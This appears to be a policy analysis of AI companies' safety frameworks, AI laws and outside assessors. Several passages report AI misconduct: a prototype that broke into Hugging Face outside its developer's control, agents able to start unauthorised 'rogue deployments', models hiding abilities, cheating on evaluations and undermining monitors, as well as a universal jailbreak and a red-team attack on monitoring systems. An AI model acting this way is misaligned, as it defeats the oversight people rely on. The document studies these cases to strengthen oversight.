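OpenAI made one part of the framework stricter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical 2025 post, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the earlier version had barely covered. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Ten months later, OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the rule on internal use that the post had welcomed.

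OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category of dangerous capability. The revised framework tracks only dangers that meet five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure the capability and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. One safety researcher told Fortune that persuasion was hard to test before release and that OpenAI could reasonably deal with it through its terms of service. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies dropping risks from their rules just as models came close to posing them.

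After OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework, the subject returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the company wrote in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the same category, and OpenAI could not by itself remove it from the list of risks that regulators expected the company to address.

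### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and its own first warning about Astra, that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and covers monitoring, alignment and security during both training and deployment. It also planned to involve outside organisations.

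OpenAI had good reason to rewrite its rules, because the existing ones had done little to make it assess the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what it could do. Requiring monitoring or a capability rating during training would correct this mistake and make the commitment more demanding.

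OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The paper offered some initial guidelines, and the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release but does not set new thresholds.

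The delay had one good effect. OpenAI made its September determination about Astra under the definition of Critical it had written in 2025, before it knew which model would meet it. If OpenAI had replaced the definition in August, nobody could have ruled out that it had fitted the new threshold to Astra.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version was more specific, recommending a security level for each critical capability level. In September, the company added harmful manipulation as a category, said more about models that might resist human control, and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

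These changes mostly widened the framework, but the company's promises to stop have drawn the same criticism as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, urges Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and says it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

### How the frameworks compare

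The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The paper examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 and scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. To find out what was already achievable, the researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion. This peer ceiling was 54 per cent.

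| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company might do more or less than it promises. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, but good evidence that outsiders have few commitments to hold it to. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's leading score is for an earlier version that still contained the unilateral pause.

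Discretionary wording was one of the main problems. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The researchers accepted that this flexibility might be practical when the technology is so uncertain. But it also lets a company act in very different ways without breaking its commitments.

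Stelling and colleagues also warned that several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 95 per cent of misuse attempts and another's stop 90 per cent, and each company may weaken its safeguards as long as they stay slightly better than the worst competitor's. If a third company releases a similar model with safeguards that stop 50 per cent, the first two could drop to just above 50 per cent without breaking their rules. Anthropic feared that the least careful developer would set the industry's pace, and under clauses like these that developer could also set the industry's standard of protection.

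Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index*, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, and it advised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable or tie them to levels of risk. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

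The index also concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, sometimes citing competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause, but only if many companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under verifiable terms. They had not specified what would trigger or end such a pause, or who would rule on disputes.

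The two assessments agree that thresholds are too vague, but they are not fully independent, because the index grades frameworks on the same four parts as the SaferAI study. The index's publisher campaigns for stricter rules, and one of its seven reviewers leads Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face breach. The finding about pauses is easier to trust in Anthropic's case, because anyone can check it by comparing the company's own texts.

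### Telling a correction from an evasion

Companies are right that rules written early will contain mistakes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model that could copy itself and survive without help at the level first considered did not need ASL-3 safeguards after all. Its first policy also required tests every three months. Keeping that timetable would not have made anyone safer, because it pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. They once finished three days late because they were improving their methods.

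But a promise is most useful when keeping it would harm the company that made it, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to change it. Suppose a company would lose 100 units of value by holding back a model, 300 by openly breaking its promise, through lost trust and legal trouble, and 40 by amending the promise. If it cared only about these losses, it would amend. It would keep the promise unchanged only if holding back the model meant losing less than 40, however much it would lose from a breach. Real companies have other motives, but the example shows why the procedure for amendments matters as much as the promise.

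How much criticism a company faces for amending a commitment also depends on who notices the change. Anthropic was widely criticised for removing the pause, but it changed its security standard by revising a footnote. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a legitimate adjustment from a weakened commitment unless companies publish changelogs and give reasons. Anthropic publishes a changelog and, for most recent versions, a marked-up copy showing every alteration. This makes its changes easier to criticise than those of a company that only replaces the document, but it does not delay or prevent them.

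It would help if each company set a fixed limit on the risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. The company could then justify replacing a poor test or an unnecessary safeguard by showing that the risk remained below the limit. If it changed the limit itself, everyone could see that it had changed its promise. Every company in the SaferAI study scored below 25 per cent on defining such a limit.

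A notice period would address last-minute changes. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows up to 30 days after a material update to publish the change and its justification. If Anthropic had been required to give 60 days' notice before loosening a rule, its May 2025 change could not have applied to Opus 4 on the day of release. The company would have had to meet the old security standard, delay the model, or admit that it was making an exception. The notice period would apply only to loosened rules, so stricter ones could still take effect at once.

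A company that has to give notice of amendments could still time them around its releases by planning ahead. Keeping models already in training under the old text would make this harder, as would regular reviews that aren't tied to any particular model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European code, provides for a changelog and a reassessment at least once a year. It also requires at least one defined tier of risk beyond what the company's models can currently do, so that the company writes the next threshold before it has a model whose release that threshold could delay. Anthropic dropped a similar requirement in March 2025.

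Requiring consent from a body outside management would be a stronger check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is suitable, but the company's rules for using it are inconsistent. A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors needs the Trust's approval, yet the board only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy that contains this requirement. Giving the Trust a veto over changes that loosen the rules would close that gap, but the Trust might block a sound correction that it did not understand. An emergency exception to the veto, published with reasons and an expiry date, would limit the damage.

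A company could also rate its existing models under both the old and the new wording before an amendment took effect. If the ratings were the same, the change would look like a clarification. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to defend the difference in public. Before OpenAI replaces the 2025 definition of Critical, it could do this with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. It has promised to involve outside organisations in its new approach, but has not said whether any of them could block a change.

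## What the law says about who decides

Few laws let anyone outside a company overrule its decision that a model is below a threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with rules elsewhere, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. California and New York therefore require companies to have thresholds and be honest about them, but leave the companies to apply them. The European Union can overrule a company directly. Two rival US federal proposals would let the government stop a model, and they differ mainly over whether the government must convince a judge first.

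### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer sets thresholds and assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state sets no capability thresholds.

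A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

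An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard regardless of the company's own framework. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter successor that lets companies fill in its requirements as they establish best practices.

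Only the state attorney general can sue under SB 53. Penalties depend on the severity of the offence, up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover.

To win a case about a disputed threshold, the attorney general would have to show that the company broke its own framework, not just that the model was dangerous. If the framework leaves the decision to the company's overall judgment, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does, a company that followed its procedure and reached the wrong answer has probably complied.

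The law also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its framework. If the company's staff had concluded that a model was over a threshold and the company told the public the opposite, the attorney general could sue even if the framework was vague. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it applies more readily to dishonesty and carelessness than to honest mistakes.

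SB 53 does not specify whose reading prevails when a framework is ambiguous. Its good-faith exemption covers a company's statements about its compliance, but not the compliance itself. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant would therefore be a better defence against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its framework. A court might still hesitate to fine a company for breaking its framework if the company could reasonably have read the rule differently.

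Companies can also change the rule, but they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. A company could loosen a requirement on the day it releases a model and explain why a month later. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law basically required a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

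A legal duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. The best remedy is for the state to insist on detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

The report describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that advocates stronger federal rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about the legal powers, because SB 53 does not let the state test a model or order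 an audit. But the law does give the state new information, because it requires companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and it protects employees who report dangers. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs better means of evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents.

The incident reporting requirement may not cover events like the Hugging Face breach. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. It might have qualified under another heading, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but OpenAI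 would again have had to judge how dangerous its prototype was.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature had voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also followed California's approach.

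### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but if its arguments do not demonstrate this, the European Commission rejects them and the duties apply. This is a rule-out standard that an outsider enforces, but it determines only which models the duties cover, not whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

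Companies covered by these duties must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. They can show this by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks. A company that signs this chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, justify how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. It may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before release, it must report its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

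The company therefore makes the first determination, but the AI Office does not have to accept it. The Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can also alert the Office to a danger. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can do this without showing that the company broke its own framework.

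Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to influence a decision about a release.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. There has been little time to see how the Commission will use them. The code leaves companies to propose what counts as acceptable. To overrule a company, the AI Office would have to defend a different judgment using evidence that comes largely from that company. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so it probably would not have covered the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

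### The federal bills

The US government has already restricted AI models without relying on an AI safety law. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law. In response, Anthropic blocked both models for all users. The Cato Institute complained that the government had given no public explanation. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argued that, under the administration's written policy, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable without explicit approval.

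The order shows that an outsider with the power to overrule a company may use it without stating a threshold or publishing evidence. Both texts below would replace some of that discretion with a procedure.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July. The bill grew out of a discussion draft from June. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities motivated Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. The other text is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers before Politico published it on 16 October.

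The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both let the government act only against an imminent catastrophe, and both use California's figures of 50 people or $1 billion. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act, and on Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) for Anthropic's draft.

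| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Evidence needed | A written finding, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | A detailed case, which the court judges "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
| The model during the dispute | Restricted as soon as the company receives the order | Unrestricted until the court acts |
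| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them and checks their independence | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce sets and updates them | Commerce cannot set them |

Both texts require the government to justify its action, but they differ on whether it can restrict a model while the evidence is still in doubt. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict a model first and defend the order afterwards, at a hearing and then in court. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's draft leaves the model in use until the government has persuaded a judge, which makes it a rule-in standard. That delay could defeat the purpose of restricting a model whose danger is supposed to be imminent.

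Critics also objected to the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the court would be required to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also bar states from suspending models on these grounds. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

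Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim, though mostly critical, thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research. On 1 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress to regulate the leading developers, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals had been poorly received outside the company.

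The June order is the best argument for putting a judge in charge, since a court would at least require reasons. But the FRONTIER Act also requires written reasons, along with expiry dates and judicial review, and it would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It may not stop an official from citing another ground, such as export control. That gap would be worth closing, but it does not justify leaving a model available while the court decides.

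Neither text makes an emergency order depend on whether a model has crossed the company's threshold. A model could be Critical under OpenAI's framework without posing an imminent catastrophe if its safeguards work. The government might therefore never have to rule on whether the model crossed the threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to doing so in its provisions for ordinary oversight. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could limit vague promises. An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The department could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, which includes any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. Under these rules,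 the department could have required an outsider to report on whether OpenAI had followed its framework, including the pledge to halt, after the Hugging Face breach.

The verifier's standard is loose, however. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $50 billion, so the safeguards would be acceptable. A company with a very useful product could therefore take a risk that most people would refuse, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk.

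The ordinary process is also slow compared with a release. If a verifier decided its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to the company and the department. The company would then have 21 days to send the department its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. The two steps could take up to 28 days, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its doubts about the model. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophe would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, but only the secretary could stop the model.

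Both texts would override the state laws on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under Anthropic's draft, stronger rules would then need another act of Congress, because the Commerce Department could not raise the standards itself. Companies have rewritten their own thresholds several times in a year, so a law that only Congress can update would soon be out of date.

### Government testers

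Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can examine models before release by agreement with the developers. They can measure what a model can do and try to break its safeguards, but a company does not need their approval to release the model.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that a worrying test result can oblige a company to do very little. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI had found the model to be the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had kept its comparably capable Mythos from the general public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

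AISI tested those safeguards too, and its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that testers it had hired confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw, and Transformer did not claim that the model was dangerous. Voluntary testing had already helped by finding a serious weakness before the launch. A developer might also be less willing to share an unfinished model with an institute that could veto the release, which is a fair reason to keep some early testing informal. But it does not explain why a company should be free to launch before the testers have checked its repair. That check would require OpenAI to stop changing the safeguards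 and wait for the result, and AISI had no power to require either.

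## Outside assessors and what power they have over a determination

An outside assessor is a person or body, such as AISI, that examines a developer's models or safety claims without working for the developer. It may have any of four powers: to see the evidence, publish a view of it, make the determination, or stop the company from going ahead. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave assessors much more access and more freedom to publish, but both companies kept the power to make the determination and to decide whether to stop.

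### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which confidential details it could disclose. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

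METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model. Such a review could cover models that a company never releases, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

The companies could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its confidential information. It could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These terms made it easier for four competitors to take part, but they also meant that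 a company facing a bad finding could have left without the public learning that it had joined.

A later agreement gave METR less freedom. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

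In that report, METR found that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. If METR had used confidential data to reach the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have kept that conclusion from the public. A favourable report under such terms is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from an assessor who was free to publish unfavourable findings.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

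Embedded assessors work inside a company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice in AI to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an outsider who tested only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose long before any release.

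In September, after the breach, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded assessors ongoing access, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

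Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes, although it had the power to veto METR's review of its February *Risk Report*. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. If Anthropic again reported a staff survey as unanimous when one answer was missing, the team could correct the claim without asking permission.

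Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The team's access is similar, but a bank examiner works for a government agency that can give the bank orders, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over the company.

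### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will also investigate whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

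These scopes cover alignment, monitoring and training. None includes deciding whether a model is High or Critical, but the assessors' findings could still matter to that decision. If Apollo found that models were hiding abilities, for example, OpenAI would have less reason to trust a low test score.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how disputes work. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first talks to its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and it may approach the committee directly if that fails. OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

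Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under this rule, it could not have told the public anything it learned about the July prototype. The committee will receive the complete findings, so OpenAI's board could act on them, but outsiders would not know that action was needed.

Apollo faces a different restriction. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo that colleagues believed a model was Critical, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential evidence, though not simply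 because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI can ask all four assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors disclosed them. Delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is no such reason to delay a finding that a company has misread its own threshold.

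The agreements also have conflict-of-interest rules that include disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where an assessor may work afterwards. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts. This screening protects OpenAI's secrets but does little to reassure readers who worry that an assessor is too close to the company. That worry seems strongest for Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

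Critics said OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

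| Arrangement | See the evidence | Publish a view | Make the determination | Stop the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and some internal information | Only with OpenAI's approval | No | No |
| Frontier Risk Report | Top internal models and confidential answers from four companies | Yes, but companies could redact or withdraw | No | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Yes, with redactions in set categories | No | No |
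| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Yes, with redactions and limits on using staff interviews | No | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Yes, but only about released models | No | No |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Yes, with redactions and possible delay | No | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Yes, with redactions and possible delay | No | No |
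| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | What it needs to judge safeguards | Reports to the company and the Commerce Department | Only on whether safeguards are adequate | No, but it can alert the commerce secretary |

Outside assessors can still have influence by publishing their findings. NPR reported that an outside assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research had led to calls for new regulation. But a company can disagree with a critical report and release its model anyway.

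### Three ways to move the decision outside the company

Adjudication, a binding decision by someone other than the developer, could come from a licensed private verifier, a standing panel of experts, or a regulator with examiners on site. The FRONTIER Act contains part of the private verifier design, and banking and nuclear power offer models for the regulator. The table gives one workable set of terms for each design, but no current bill contains all of these terms.

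| | Licensed verifier | Standing panel | Regulator with examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A public agency licenses firms and assigns one to each developer | Developers, government testing institutes and independent researchers each choose a third of the members | The government employs the examiners |
| Who pays | The developer, through a fee that the agency collects | All large developers, through a levy | All large developers, through a levy |
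| Standard of proof | The developer must show that the model is below the threshold | The same, and four-fifths of the panel must agree | The same, with written reasons if the regulator disagrees |
| Appeal | A second verifier, then a court | New reviewers who see the same evidence | Officials who were not involved, then a court |

The verifier is closest to existing law. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois already requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its AI law. But an annual audit comes too late for most releases. If an agency assigned the verifier and collected the fee, the verifier would not risk losing its next contract by reporting honestly. The verifier would also need to answer a much narrower question than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which is whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. It would need to decide only whether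 the developer has shown that the model is below Critical.

A panel could start without a new law, because developers could bind themselves to its decisions by contract, as buyers and sellers of insurance on Greek debt did. Assessors and government institutes would need the right to submit questions to it. Otherwise the panel would share the defect of the one Microsoft and OpenAI planned for AGI, which could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

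The voting rule would matter as much as the membership. Suppose the panel had 15 members, five from each group, and needed 12 votes to clear a model. This could protect the public, because the developers' five appointees would need seven of the other ten members to agree. But requiring 12 votes to find that a model *had* crossed the threshold could protect the company, because any four members could block the finding and the developers would have five. The first rule would also let four excessively worried members keep costly safeguards on a harmless model, so the developer would need a way to appeal.

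A regulator with resident examiners would have the most power, since it could see the evidence continuously and give orders. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear plants, banks, meat producers and drug manufacturers already accept inspectors on site. For AI, they propose starting with embedded assessors who take serious concerns to the company's board and, as a last resort, to a government body. The government would then be better informed, but the assessor's finding would not be binding unless a legislature gave a regulator power over the determination itself.

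All three would need rules about evidence. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that an outside report should state exactly which claim a test supports and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, AISI increased a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI accepts that such a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. An adjudicator applying a rule-out standard should therefore not clear a model on that score alone, however low.

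How an assessor counts cheating also matters, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the playbook, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six when METR excluded successes achieved by cheating. An adjudicator should decide how to count such attempts before it knows how that choice will affect the result.

### Objections to outside adjudication

Few people can do this work. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Gyges considers METR too small to check Anthropic. But capacity is growing. METR's March pilot took three person-weeks, while Apollo's project at OpenAI should take about 100 person-weeks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and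 Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $400 million a year between them. A panel could also manage with fewer people than a regulator, because it would hear only disputed cases. In 2026 the main public disputes over OpenAI's cyber thresholds concerned three models: GPT-5.3-Codex, the July prototype and Astra.

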